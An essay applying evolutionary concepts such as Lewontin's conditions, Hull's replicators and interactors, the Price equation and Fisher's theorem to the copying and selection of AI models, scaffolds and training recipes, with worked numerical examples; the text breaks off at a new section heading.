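# What Counts as the Replicator When AI Models Are Under Selection

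## What natural selection requires, and what replicators and interactors are

Natural selection is the process in which some variants become more common than others because they leave more successors and those successors resemble them. Biologists developed the idea for plants and animals, but it does not depend on cells or DNA, and Darwin extended it to languages. More recently, philosophers and computer scientists have asked whether it also applies to artificial intelligence. An AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers that a developer sets by training. People often copy these models, modify the copies, and stop using the ones that don't work well for them. Whether that amounts to natural selection, and which traits would spread if it does, depends on what exactly people are copying. A replicator is anything of which copies exist.

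When a company switches from one AI tool to another, it is not obvious what has gained ground. In June 2026 OpenAI offered companies two free months of Codex, its AI agent for writing software, if they gave up a rival tool, chiefly Anthropic's Claude Code. According to Tech Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic Coding War* (2026), the offer came with a one-click migration tool, and Anthropic responded within hours by raising Claude Code's weekly usage limits by half. If a company takes the offer, the winner might be the file of numbers that makes up the network behind Codex, since that network now runs on more machines. It might be the instructions that OpenAI's engineers wrote for the network, which are included in every session. It might also be the product, whichever network it uses this month, or OpenAI's training method, because the company's fees help pay for the next model built the same way.

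These descriptions do not always match in practice. In *Cursor vs Claude Code vs Codex*, van der Lee (2026) tells programmers to decide where an agent should run and, separately, whether they want one provider's models or several. An agent that accepts several providers' models can keep its customers while the network inside it changes. The instructions also change while the product keeps its name. In caleb.software's *Goodbye Claude, Hello Pi* (2026), a developer describes leaving Claude Code for another agent program, Pi, mostly because of faults in the program around the model. By the developer's count, Claude Code had gone through 244 releases that year by 21 September, and over three quarters of them changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before the user types anything) or the descriptions of its tools.

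Evolutionary biologists were similarly confused about genes and organisms in the 1970s. The vocabulary that came out of that confusion applies fairly well to AI.

### Lewontin's conditions

In a herd of deer that wolves hunt, some deer run faster than others. The faster ones escape more often and so leave more fawns, and their fawns tend to be fast too. Over generations, the herd's average speed rises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) opens with much the same example.

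The geneticist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection in *The Units of Selection* (1970). Individuals differ in build, physiology or behaviour; the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates; and parents and offspring correlate in how much they contribute to later generations, or "fitness is heritable". Fitness means reproductive success, so a deer in excellent health that never has offspring has no fitness. The population changes while all three conditions hold.

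The first condition excludes a herd in which every deer runs equally fast. Wolves may eat half of it, but the survivors will be no faster than the deer that died. The second excludes differences that affect neither survival nor breeding, such as a quirk in the shape of the ears. The third excludes speed that a deer owes to circumstances. If the fast deer are fast only because they grew up on good pasture, and their fawns grow up just anywhere, wolves can catch slow deer every winter without the herd getting any faster. A family that stays on the good pasture is a trickier case, since its fawns do resemble their mothers, but only because they eat the same grass. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, quotes a version of the conditions by the biologist John Endler that handles this case by requiring the resemblance to be at least partly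 independent of a shared environment. Two AI models that behave alike because their developers trained them on the same websites raise the same difficulty.

Lewontin later reworded the conditions in an essay that most people cite from a 1985 book. In this version, traits vary among the members of a species; the variation is partly heritable, so offspring resemble their parents more than unrelated individuals; and different variants leave different numbers of offspring, either immediately or in later generations. The chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* quotes him as calling these three conditions "necessary as well as sufficient".

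The change moves the heritability requirement from fitness to the trait. Godfrey-Smith illustrates the difference with an example about height, adapted here to speed. In the speed version, fast deer leave more fawns this year, and speed runs in families. Next year the wolves are gone and speed no longer matters, but the herd is faster than it was. The 1985 wording covers this case and the 1970 wording does not, because the fawns inherited their parents' speed but not their reproductive success. Biologists do not usually require fitness itself to be heritable, so the later wording is better on this point. It also suits AI better, because the market shifts with every product launch and a trait that spreads in one round of copying may be worth nothing in the next.

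The later wording is worse in other respects. It counts offspring, so it excludes pure culling, as when wolves have taken the slower deer but no fawns have been born yet. The 1970 version mentions survival, so it includes culling. Godfrey-Smith regards culling as part of natural selection but not sufficient for it, because if deaths were enough, the heredity condition would be unnecessary. The company that cancels its Claude Code subscriptions has so far only culled. Selection in the full sense also requires that something about the survivor pass into further copies.

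Counting offspring also ignores time. Another of Godfrey-Smith's cases translates into deer as follows. Leave out the males, and suppose that every doe bears two daughters of her own type and then dies, type A at the age of one year and type B at two. All does leave the same number of offspring, so the 1985 conditions register no difference in fitness, although A will soon swamp B. Rates of increase put this right. If $l(x)$ is the chance of reaching age $x$ and $m(x)$ the number of offspring at that age, a type's yearly growth factor $\lambda$ is the solution of

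$$1 = \sum_x \lambda^{-x}\, l(x)\, m(x)$$

This gives $\lambda = 2$ for A and $\lambda = \sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, for B. After ten years, one A doe has become 1,024 does and one B doe has become 32. So anyone who calls one AI system fitter than another has to say what they are counting and over what period.

Lewontin stressed that the conditions specify no mechanism of inheritance, so the deer would evolve just as well if mothers taught their fawns to run. The conditions do not require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. Godfrey-Smith adds that variation need not be random. He also draws no theoretical line between natural and artificial selection, so deer that a farmer breeds for speed meet the conditions as fully as deer that wolves hunt.

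The breadth of these conditions allowed the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks to apply them to AI systems, but it is also their weakness. In *The Selfish Machine*, a reply to Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich object that Lewontin's criteria are only a minimal definition, which a process can satisfy to a greater or lesser degree. For example, selection on a farm and selection in a forest both meet the criteria but produce very different deer.

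### Replicators, vehicles and interactors

In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), Richard Dawkins argued that organisms do not last long enough to be the units of selection. Each deer, for example, is a new mixture of its parents' genes, and that mixture is broken up when the deer breeds. As Godfrey-Smith (2000) summarises the argument in *The Replicator in Retrospect*, organisms are as fleeting as clouds or dust storms, and only something that lasts through many generations can figure in a long process of selection. Genes last in the form of copies. Dawkins generalised the gene into the replicator, "anything in the universe of which copies are made", and held that replicators have three basic properties: longevity, fecundity (the number of copies) and copy-fidelity (their accuracy).

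On this scheme, the deer is a vehicle. It houses the replicators and can be thought of as a machine for preserving and spreading them. Although deer produce deer, Dawkins does not count them as replicators. One of his reasons, which also serves as a test, is that organisms do not pass on changes in their structure. A doe who loses an ear to a wolf does not bear one-eared fawns, whereas a mutation in her egg cells can turn up in all her descendants.

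The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Units and Levels of Selection* describes two further distinctions Dawkins drew between replicators. DNA in a doe's egg cell is a germ-line replicator because it could be the ancestor of an endless line of copies. Her skin cells copy the same DNA when they divide, but those copies die with her, so the DNA in her skin is a dead-end replicator. The second distinction is whether a replicator affects its own chances of being copied. A gene that lengthens the legs does, so it is active. A stretch of DNA that no cell ever reads is passive, because its content makes no difference to how often cells copy it. Dawkins expected adaptations to build up around replicators that are both active and germ-line.

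Stephen Jay Gould objected, in terms of the herd, that a wolf meets a whole deer, never a gene. The deer's speed depends on legs, lungs and nerves and on many genes acting together, and no one can credit each gene with its own separate part of the animal. The philosopher David Hull replied in 1980 that the two camps were using one phrase, "unit of selection", for two different roles. In Hull's later wording, a replicator is "an entity that passes on its structure largely intact in successive replications". An interactor is an entity that "interacts as a cohesive whole with its environment", with the effect that some replicators leave more copies than others. The genes for speed are replicators and the deer are interactors. Selection happens when differences in how well interactors survive and multiply cause differences in how many copies the replicators leave.

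One reason to replace the word vehicle with interactor is that Dawkins gave vehicles a secondary role, and later admitted to having coined the word "not to praise it but to bury it". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) gives a better reason. A vehicle is a container that its contents build and guide, which describes a deer and its genes but little else. Some genes get into more than their share of sperm cells through their own chemical effects, without relying on anything the animal does, and such a gene is both replicator and interactor. Hull's definition requires only that what happens to the interactor changes the relative numbers of the replicators, so the link between them doesn't have to run through the growth of an embryo. Without that latitude the scheme would be little use for AI, where a prompt sits in its own text file and nothing grows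 from it.

Hull and Dawkins also disagreed about organisms that reproduce without sex. If a doe could produce exact clones of herself, Hull would have counted the whole doe as a replicator, while Dawkins would have counted only her genome. Godfrey-Smith sides with Hull.

### Why "what is the replicator?" is not "what is selected?"

Identifying the interactor does not identify the replicator, or vice versa. Someone could watch wolves chase deer for years and establish that whole deer live or die by their speed, yet still not know whether deer pass on speed through genes or through teaching. Sequencing every genome in the forest would not show whether selection acts mainly between individual deer or between herds.

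The same replicator may also have more than one interactor. Lewontin describes gene variants in house mice that reach more than their fair share of working sperm. They kill or sterilise any mouse with two copies, and in the sterile cases a small population can die out once all its members carry two copies. Sperm, mice and populations are all interactors for the same stretch of DNA, which succeeds at the level of sperm but fails at the levels of mice and populations.

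In the case of the company and its coding agents, the buyer compared whole working products, including each one's network, instructions, tools and price. The whole agent is therefore the natural candidate for the interactor, but that doesn't mean anyone will copy all of it. After a good quarter, OpenAI might copy the network onto more machines, reuse the instructions with a different network, or reuse the training method to produce a new network.

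A third question often comes up here, which is whose good the process serves. Dawkins (1982), in *Replicators and Vehicles*, answered that "all adaptations are for the preservation of DNA". Godfrey-Smith considers talk of an ultimate beneficiary a metaphor. In his view, there are facts about which things left copies and which things had their dealings with the world improved by some trait, but no further fact about who really benefited. That seems right, and it is a reason for caution about calling any replicator selfish, whether it is a gene or a piece of software. Hull held that the lineage is what evolves, meaning the chain of ancestors and descendants that changes as selection proceeds, rather than the gene or the deer.

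### Selection without faithful copies

Godfrey-Smith argues that selection does not always need a replicator, although Dawkins and Hull both wrote as though it does. Under Lewontin's conditions, offspring must resemble their parents more than they resemble other members of the population. Because this requirement is comparative, even a weak resemblance can meet it. A replicator must pass on its structure largely intact, which is a much stricter requirement.

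Selection can raise a population's average even when inheritance is poor, as a calculation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* shows. The original example concerns size, but the same numbers work for speed. Suppose that deer reproduce without mating, and start with one deer of speed 0.75 and one of speed 1. The slow deer leaves three fawns, with speeds of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.95, an average of 0.85. The fast deer leaves four, with speeds of 0.8, 0.8, 1 and 1, an average of 0.9. The parents differ by 0.25, but the averages for their fawns differ by only 0.05, so heritability, the slope of offspring on parents, is only 0.2. The population's average speed still rises from 0.875 to about 0.879. It would have stayed at 0.875 if both deer had left the same number of fawns with those family averages, so the whole gain comes from selection.

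In the entry's second example, the slow deer's fawns have speeds of 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the fast deer's fawns have speeds of 0.75, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.25. Each family's average speed equals its parent's, so heritability is a perfect 1, even though none of the fast deer's fawns matches its parent.

Defenders of the replicator have a reply. In the first example two things happened together: selection gave the fast deer an extra fawn, and something else, which works like mutation, dragged the fast family's speed down and pushed the slow family's up. Strip out the second process and what remains is selection acting on what stayed the same from parent to offspring. On this view the replicator names what persists, and a replicator analysis describes selection in its pure form, whereas Lewontin's conditions describe it mixed with whatever else is going on. (The Price equation, a general formula for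 evolutionary change, keeps the two parts separate.)

The arithmetic supports Godfrey-Smith's view that selection can occur without replicators. The reply is stronger when the question is what selection can build. If four fifths of every advantage vanishes in each generation, improvements hardly accumulate, and Godfrey-Smith grants that replicators are very important to life on Earth. DNA persists, as molecules or as lines of copies, through the animal's whole life. In AI, it therefore makes sense to look for selection in loose copying as well as exact duplication, but to expect less cumulative change where the copying is loose.

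Godfrey-Smith's definition of a copy has two parts. Y is a replicate of X if Y is similar to X in the relevant respects, and if X helped to bring Y about in a way that accounts for the similarity. X does not have to carry out the copying. A page on a photocopier cannot copy itself, but its contents explain what is on the copy, which is enough. Recurrence alone does not make something a replicate. Hooves appear in every generation of deer, but a chipped hoof has no effect on the hooves of the next generation.

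Some cases are less clear than genes or hooves. Suppose that fawns learn an escape route by following their mothers. The route exists first as a run through the trees and then as a memory in the fawn's brain, and a mistake at either stage can pass to the next generation. Godfrey-Smith, whose own example is birdsong, still accepts cases like this as good candidates for replicators. But if a fawn works out its route from a dozen older deer, the terrain and its own near misses, no single earlier route is responsible for the new one. The route is then no longer a replicator, even if routes in the same forest remain much alike.

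Whether an offspring is similar enough to its parent to count as a copy depends on the level of detail at which they are compared. A fast deer's fast fawn is a copy if only speed matters, but no offspring is identical to its parent in every detail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that without a principled way to choose the level of detail, the claim that replication is fundamental becomes arbitrary. AI systems raise the same problem, since two of them may be identical number for number or alike only in how they answer certain questions.

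### What people copy in AI

Godfrey-Smith has a name for things that reproduce only as part of something larger or through the work of some other entity, as viruses and chromosomes do: scaffolded reproducers. Most of what people copy in AI is of this sort. (The word scaffold also has a separate meaning in AI, which comes up below.)

The weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Together with the architecture, which is the network's fixed layout, they determine how the network responds to any input. They are stored in files that can be copied like any other, and each copy contains every number.

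An instance is one running copy of a model. To start one, an operator copies only the weights into a machine's working memory, and many instances can run from the same weights file at once. Anything an instance picks up during a conversation stays in that conversation unless someone saves it and gives it to another instance.

Fine-tuning means further training a copy of a model's weights, usually on a much smaller set of examples, to adapt it to some purpose such as legal work or a politer tone. The resulting model, a fine-tuned derivative, starts with its parent's weights, and the further training changes some or all of them.

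In distillation, a developer collects the outputs of one model, the teacher, and trains another, the student, to produce similar ones. The student is often smaller and may have a different architecture. The developer does not need to copy the teacher's weights, only its answers, worked solutions, or sometimes the probabilities it assigned to each possible next word.

The scaffold is everything around a model that turns it into an agent: prompts, tools, stored memory, and the code that passes messages between them. Programmers also call it a harness, and Pi, the program in the caleb.software account, is one. A scaffold consists of text and software, so a developer can copy it line by line without changing the network, and can often use it with a different network.

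Finally, there is the training recipe, which consists of the data, code, settings and tests a developer uses to train a model. A developer who builds a successor from scratch starts with random weights rather than the old model's, and reuses the recipe, or the parts of it that seemed to work. Anyone with access could copy the recipe's files exactly, but part of the recipe exists only as the engineers' habits and hunches.

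## How to find where heritable variation in fitness lies

When one AI agent spreads at another's expense, the cause may be its model, its scaffold, or how well the two fit together, and some of the advantage may disappear in the next round of copying. To find out what selection is acting on, we need to know which differences in reproductive success the successors inherit. Evolutionary biologists work this out with an equation that George Price published in 1970.

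### The Price equation

The equation compares a population of ancestors with a population of descendants, and concerns the average of some trait that one can express as a number:

$$\bar{w}\,\Delta\bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w,z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

Here $z_i$ is the trait value of ancestor $i$, such as a deer's speed, or 1 for an agent with a certain scaffold and 0 for any other agent. The fitness $w_i$ is the number of descendants ancestor $i$ leaves, and $\bar{w}$ is the average fitness. $\Delta z_i$ is the average trait value among the descendants of $i$ minus $z_i$, and $\Delta\bar{z}$ is the change in the population's average trait value. The covariance $\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)$ is the average of $w \times z$ minus the product of the averages of $w$ and $z$. It is positive when ancestors with high trait values leave more descendants. $\mathrm{E}$ is the average over all ancestors.

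The derivation takes two lines. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, writes $q_i$ for the share of the ancestors that are of type $i$, and $q_i'$ for the share of the descendants that come from type $i$, whatever those descendants are like. It follows that $q_i' = q_i w_i/\bar{w}$. If $z_i'$ is the average trait value among the descendants of $i$, then

$$\Delta\bar{z} = \sum_i q_i' z_i' - \sum_i q_i z_i = \sum_i (q_i' - q_i)\,z_i + \sum_i q_i'\,(z_i' - z_i)$$

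The sum with $(q_i' - q_i)$ is the selection term, $\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)/\bar{w}$. It measures the change that occurs because some ancestors contribute more than others. The sum with $(z_i' - z_i)$ is the transmission term, $\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)/\bar{w}$. It measures the change that occurs because descendants differ from their ancestors, whatever the cause. The derivation requires no assumptions about genes. It also allows a descendant to have several ancestors, each assigned a fraction of it, so it suits an agent whose model and scaffold come from different places.

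Of the two deer with poor inheritance, the slow one (speed 0.75) had three fawns and the fast one (speed 1) had four, so average fitness is 3.5 and the covariance of fitness with speed is 0.0625. Selection therefore adds 0.0625/3.5, or about 0.018, to average speed. On average, the slow deer's fawns are 0.1 faster than their parent and the fast deer's are 0.1 slower. Because the fast deer had more fawns, transmission lowers average speed by about 0.014. The net change is about 0.004, which matches the rise in average speed from 0.875 to 0.879.

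The split between selection and inheritance is not clean. The two families' biases would cancel exactly if the deer left equal numbers of fawns, so the 0.014 arises only because fitness and inheritance interact. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* gives this interaction its own term, $\mathrm{Cov}(w,\Delta z)$. The philosopher Samir Okasha counts it with selection, which would attribute 0.004 to selection and nothing to inheritance. Godfrey-Smith sees no principled reason to prefer either way of counting, and the example supports him, since the herd ends up equally fast under both.

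A related ambiguity matters more for AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when biologists apply the equation to groups, selection among the individuals within a group ends up in the term that otherwise represents inheritance. Suppose a company tries fifty system prompts on its coding agent and puts the best one into the next release. Someone who compares whole agents across the market would record the improvement as transmission, because the new release differs from the old one, while an engineer who compares prompts inside the company would record it as selection.

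The Price equation defines selection but does not predict what selection will do. Critics call it a tautology, like a footballer's remark that the way to win is to outscore the other side. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, replies that a child who is just learning football needs to be told exactly that. Frank concedes that the equation alone cannot follow a population through several generations, because it contains no rule for how fitnesses will change. Forecasting the AI market therefore also requires a theory of the market.

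### Fisher's theorem

Now let the trait be fitness itself. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance. If transmission is perfect, so that every descendant has exactly its ancestor's fitness, then $\Delta w_i = 0$ for every $i$, the transmission term vanishes, and

$$\Delta\bar{w} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(w)}{\bar{w}}$$

This is a version of the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which Ronald Fisher published in 1930. Variance is never negative, so mean fitness can't fall, and it keeps rising until no differences in fitness remain. Harris (2026) derives the theorem this way in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, then drops the assumption of perfect transmission, since an AI that designs its own successor may produce something quite unlike itself.

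Fisher presented the theorem as exact and general. *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation* (2015) says that it holds exactly only under very restricted assumptions, which puzzled later biologists. Perfect transmission of fitness is a demanding assumption. A bit-for-bit copy of an agent can still do worse than the original did, because rivals have since improved or because most potential customers already have one.

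*The Price equation program* (2018) treats the case in which only part of an advantage is inherited. It splits each ancestor's relative advantage, $w_i/\bar{w} - 1$, into a part that some inherited factor predicts and a remainder, such as the effect of a lucky launch week. The variance in relative fitness is then $V_g + V_\epsilon$, where $V_g$ measures the heritable variation, and the next generation keeps only the gain from $V_g$. For an AI agent, the inherited factor could be the model, the scaffold or a particular combination of them.

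### Two models and two scaffolds

Suppose that there are two models, A and B, and two scaffolds, s and t. The four possible agents start in equal numbers and leave these numbers of copies:

| | As | At | Bs | Bt | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Case 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

In both cases, the variance in fitness is 1, and if developers copy each agent whole, Fisher's theorem gives a rise in mean fitness of 1/2, from 2 to 2.5.

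In case 1, six of the eight copies have scaffold t, so t rises from 50% to 75%. Four of the eight have model A, which stays at 50%. The Price equation gives the same result. The covariance between fitness and having t is 0.5, and dividing it by the mean fitness of 2 gives an increase of 0.25. The covariance for having A is zero, so its share doesn't change. Now suppose that users re-pair the copies' models and scaffolds at random. Three quarters of the new agents have t and will leave three copies each, and a quarter have s and will leave one. Mean fitness is 2.5, the same as it would be without the re-pairing, because the whole advantage was in the scaffold.

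In case 2, A works best with s and B works best with t. If developers copy agents whole, the next generation consists of three As, one At, one Bs and three Bt, and mean fitness is again 2.5. But half of these agents have A and half have t, as at the start. Random re-pairing therefore makes all four combinations equally common again, and the mean falls back to 2, losing the 0.5 gained through selection. Here the pair carries the heritable variation, but only while people copy it as a unit.

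Where heritable variation lies therefore depends on what gets copied together as well as on what works. A vendor that ships its model and scaffold as a single product keeps good combinations together, while a program that accepts any provider's model breaks them up. Lichens, partnerships of a fungus with algae or photosynthetic bacteria, can reproduce in both ways. Some spread in packets that contain both partners, but the fungus may also release spores alone, which form a new lichen only if they meet suitable algae (Godfrey-Smith 2009, *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*).

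Geneticists have worked out the general form of this problem for genes that sexual reproduction shuffles. *Competition between recombination and epistasis can cause a transition from allele to genotype selection* (2009) finds that where genes interact strongly and shuffling is rare, selection acts on whole combinations. Above a critical rate of shuffling, that regime gives way abruptly to one in which selection acts on genes separately. *Statistical Genetics and Evolution of Quantitative Traits* (2011) places populations between the two regimes partly by their heritability, here the share of the variance in fitness that comes from the separate, additive effects of the parts:

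$$h^2 = \frac{\sigma_A^2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_I^2}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ is the additive variance and $\sigma_I^2$ the variance due to interactions. This heritability is 1 in case 1 and 0 in case 2.

Real agents will mostly fall in between. If As, At, Bs and Bt leave 1, 2, 1 and 4 copies, the variance is 1.5, of which the scaffold accounts for 1, the model for 0.25 and their interaction for 0.25. Copying whole agents raises mean fitness from 2 to 2.75. Randomly re-pairing the models and scaffolds then lowers it to about 2.69, so most of the gain remains.

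### Tests on real agents

Real markets don't contain the four combinations in equal numbers. Suppose that case 1 holds but the vendors sell only As and Bt. Model B then rises from 50% to 75% although it contributes nothing, because it is sold only with the better scaffold. Its covariance with fitness is therefore positive. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* calls this a correlated response, and deals with it by requiring that differences in the trait be a partial cause of the differences in reproduction, which sales figures alone can't establish.

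A tester can solve this by varying one component while holding the others fixed. For example, they can run both scaffolds with the same model, at the same price and for the same kind of user, and see which one people go on to copy. The experiment needs to cover every combination of scaffold and model, because which scaffold is fitter can depend on the model. In case 2, a tester who used only model A would conclude that s is three times as fit as t, and one who used only B would conclude the reverse.

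Where swapping is impossible, a regression can sometimes stand in for it. Biologists use a method called contextual analysis to separate the effect of an animal's own trait from that of its group's, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it as

$$\bar{w}\,\Delta\bar{z} = a\,\mathrm{Var}(Z) + b\,\mathrm{Var}(z)$$

where $Z$ is the group's trait, $z$ is the individual's, and each coefficient measures the effect of one trait with the other held constant. The same kind of regression could have one coefficient for the model and one for the scaffold. In case 2 both would be zero, and the analyst would miss the selection entirely without a further term for the match between them. If only As and Bt exist, no regression can separate the two components at all.

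Another test regresses offspring fitness on parent fitness. In case 1, after random re-pairing, the slope is 1 if the parent is defined as the agent that supplied the scaffold, and 0 if it is defined as the agent that supplied the model. In case 2, both slopes are 0 after re-pairing, but the slope is 1 when whole agents are copied.

A steep parent-offspring slope does not guarantee that selection will change anything. One of Godfrey-Smith's numerical cases, adapted here from height to skill, has six agents: three with a skill of 1 and three with a skill of 2. Five of them leave one faithful copy each. The sixth, which has a skill of 2, leaves seven copies, but three of those have a skill of 1. The slope is about 0.86 and skilled agents leave more copies on average, yet average skill stays at 1.5. Heritability looks high because the calculation gives every parent equal weight. It is therefore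 better to weight each parent by the number of copies it leaves.

The covariance can also miss selection. If prompts of medium length leave the most copies, and long and short ones leave equally few, the covariance between length and fitness can be zero despite strong selection. Since $z$ can be any quantity, one can detect this selection by measuring something other than length, such as the squared distance from the average length.

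The trend could still have nothing to do with selection. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each learner taking songs from five singers of the previous generation. In the first version, singers with simpler songs attracted more learners. In the second, learners chose their teachers at random but made the songs slightly simpler when they reproduced them. In the third, singers of complicated songs attracted more learners, but the learners simplified the songs so much that average complexity still fell. The three curves are almost identical, even though selection caused the trend only in the first version and worked against it in the third.

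System prompts could easily behave like Nettle's songs. If they get shorter every quarter, short prompts may be attracting more users, or engineers may simply be tidying up the prompts they inherit. A neutral control that chooses at random which prompts to copy, and leaves the editing and everything else unchanged, would distinguish these explanations. Any steady trend that persists under this control is not due to selection.

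Repeating the control would also show how much change to expect from chance. In case 1, t reached six of the eight copies. If each copy were equally likely to have either scaffold, six or more would have t about one time in seven. With eighty copies, sixty or more would have t less than once in ten thousand. These calculations treat each act of copying as independent, but people who choose software often follow one another, so chance will produce larger changes in real markets.

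### What counts as an offspring

According to Gardner, a claim about selection involves four things: the units, the population they belong to, the trait, and the measure of success. For deer the last is fairly straightforward. For AI agents there are at least five candidates, and they can point to different winners. In the following invented year, each agent starts with one unit on every count and ends with these:

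| What is counted | As | At | Bs | Bt | What gains share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running copies | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | Scaffold t |
| Compute | 3 | 9 | 1 | 3 | Model A and scaffold t |
| Revenue | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | The pairs As and Bt |
| Downloads | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | Scaffold s |
| Derivatives | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | Model B |

All five rows could describe the same events. Users prefer scaffold t. They have begun to give A longer jobs, so each running copy of A now takes three times as much computing power. Vendors charge high prices for the two combinations they sell as finished products and low prices for the others. Automated testing systems download a new copy of s for every test and then delete it. Only B's developer has published its model's weights, so outsiders can fine-tune B but not A.

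Some of these counts are better than others. Frank defines fitness by tracing descendants to their ancestors, and each descendant must have its own trait value. Revenue fails this requirement because dollars don't have traits such as a scaffold. It is better to treat revenue as a cause of fitness that matters when someone spends the money on more copies or on a successor. A download is a copy, but it is a dead end in Dawkins's sense if nobody runs it or copies it further. Compute fits the framework if one treats it as the size of the descendants, because Gardner's version allows larger individuals to count for more. Harris defines fitness as the computing resources that people allocate to a program's descendants.

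The choice between running copies and derivatives is harder, and botanists have had a similar argument about plants. A grove of quaking aspen may look like thousands of trees, but the stems grow from one root system and are nearly identical genetically. Some biologists count only the whole clone as an individual, so they treat a new stem as growth and only a new genetic individual as offspring. The ecologist Daniel Janzen extended this view to dandelions that make seeds without sex, describing all the plants of one clone as a single, very large tree with no trunk. Godfrey-Smith prefers a permissive view, in which reproduction comes in degrees.

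A thousand instances running from one weights file are like aspen stems, which can be counted as offspring or as growth of a single organism. If the instances are offspring, a popular model is very fit even if nobody builds on it, but if they are growth, its only offspring are derivatives and other successors. Counting running copies is more useful for learning which behaviour is common now, and counting derivatives is more useful for learning what later models will inherit. A claim that selection favours some AI trait means little unless its author specifies which count it uses.

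### Darwinian spaces

In his 2009 book, Godfrey-Smith grades the cases that pass Lewontin's test by placing them in a "Darwinian space" whose dimensions are properties that affect how selection works. O'Connor (2012), in *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, lists five: the fidelity of heredity, the supply of variation, competition within the population, the smoothness of the fitness landscape, and the degree to which success depends on an individual's intrinsic traits. Populations that score high on fidelity, smoothness and dependence on intrinsic traits are paradigm cases, which can evolve new and useful structures, while others are marginal.

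Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011) explain in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* that when fidelity is very low, copying errors destroy adaptations faster than selection can accumulate them. The pairs in case 2 are in this position once users re-pair them at random. When fidelity is perfect, no new variants arise, so selection can only sort the existing ones. Boudry and Friederich give the example of most computer viruses, some of which spread more than others but which do not mutate. DNA is copied with at most about one error per ten billion letters, which is rare enough to preserve what works and common enough to supply new variants. Boudry and Friederich argue that for AI, it is unclear whether variation will come mainly from copying errors or from designers, and whether it will come in small steps or large ones.

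A fitness landscape is smooth if small changes in a trait make small differences to success. In case 1, anyone who starts with As can improve it by changing the scaffold. Case 2 is a rugged landscape. As and Bt are both peaks, because changing one component of either cuts the number of copies from three to one. If Bt became better than As, a population of As agents could not reach it through single changes that each increase the number of copies. An engineer who understood the problem could change both components at once, but undirected variation would rarely produce that change.

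Intrinsic dependence is low when success comes from circumstances. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* gives the example of a tune that spreads because its publisher controls distribution and advertising. OpenAI's offer of two free months of Codex is similar, since any agent would gain users if its owner gave it away. Even if the offer brings in many users, selection on the agent's own traits is weak. The cells in an animal's body also have low intrinsic dependence. They vary and divide, but a cell's chance of having descendants in the next generation depends mostly on whether it belongs to the line that makes eggs or sperm. The same is true of instances in a data centre if the operator closes them according to demand rather than what they have done.

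Variants compete when one's success comes at another's expense. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) treats reproductive competition as a core attribute of the populations that undergo paradigmatic selection. Agents compete in this sense for a fixed stock of chips, but they hardly compete for downloads, since one person's download does not prevent another's.

O'Connor doubts that anyone can place real populations in such a space. Fidelity may differ from trait to trait, and a single score for smoothness can hide important differences, since a landscape that is half flat and half jagged may have the same average as one that is moderately bumpy throughout. Godfrey-Smith responds by using only scores of high, medium and low, and by treating the space as an aid to thinking. O'Connor replies that coarser scores don't help, because it isn't obvious which of the two landscapes should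 score higher, but still finds the space useful as a broad overview. System prompts illustrate the difficulty, since rewording most lines may change nothing while deleting one line breaks the agent. A score for "AI" as a whole would be of very little use. Grading one trait under one way of copying, with a stated count of offspring, is more informative.

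## Exact copies of model weights

The simplest way to reproduce an AI model is to copy its weights file. By Dawkins's three criteria, the file is an excellent replicator. It can last indefinitely, since an operator can move it to a new disk before the old one fails. Only storage limits how many copies people can make. The copies are exact, because ordinary software can compare each one with the original and repeat the transfer if a single digit differs.

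The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Dawkins's description of the selfish gene as "all replicas of a particular bit of DNA, distributed throughout the world". A model's weights are likewise one thing that exists in many places. On this view, a gene competes with its alleles, the alternative versions that could occupy the same spot on a chromosome, and not with copies of itself elsewhere in the genome. Similarly, a set of weights competes with the other models that an operator could load onto the same chips.

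A weights file does not copy itself, but neither do genes, as Lewontin complained. A cell's proteins build new genes using existing ones as patterns. The philosopher James Griesemer has proposed a stricter test, which requires part of the parent's own material to become part of the offspring. A duplicated file fails this test, but the test seems too strict, because retroviruses also fail it and they plainly evolve. Godfrey-Smith points out that a retrovirus's sequence passes from RNA to DNA and back without any piece of the parent ending up in the descendant.

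What exact copying lacks is a supply of new variants. Suppose that operators start with equal numbers of three models, A, B and C, and that in each round they replace every copy of A with one new copy, every copy of B with two and every copy of C with four. If $w_i$ is the number of copies that model $i$ leaves per round, its share of the population after $n$ rounds is

$$\frac{w_i^n}{w_A^n + w_B^n + w_C^n}$$

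C has 57% of the population after one round and 97% after five. Mean fitness rises from 2.33 to 3 in the first round, as Fisher's theorem requires, and reaches 3.94 after the fifth. It cannot exceed 4, because that is C's fitness. This process meets Lewontin's conditions until A and B are gone, but it only changes the proportions of models that developers had already trained.

### One individual or a million

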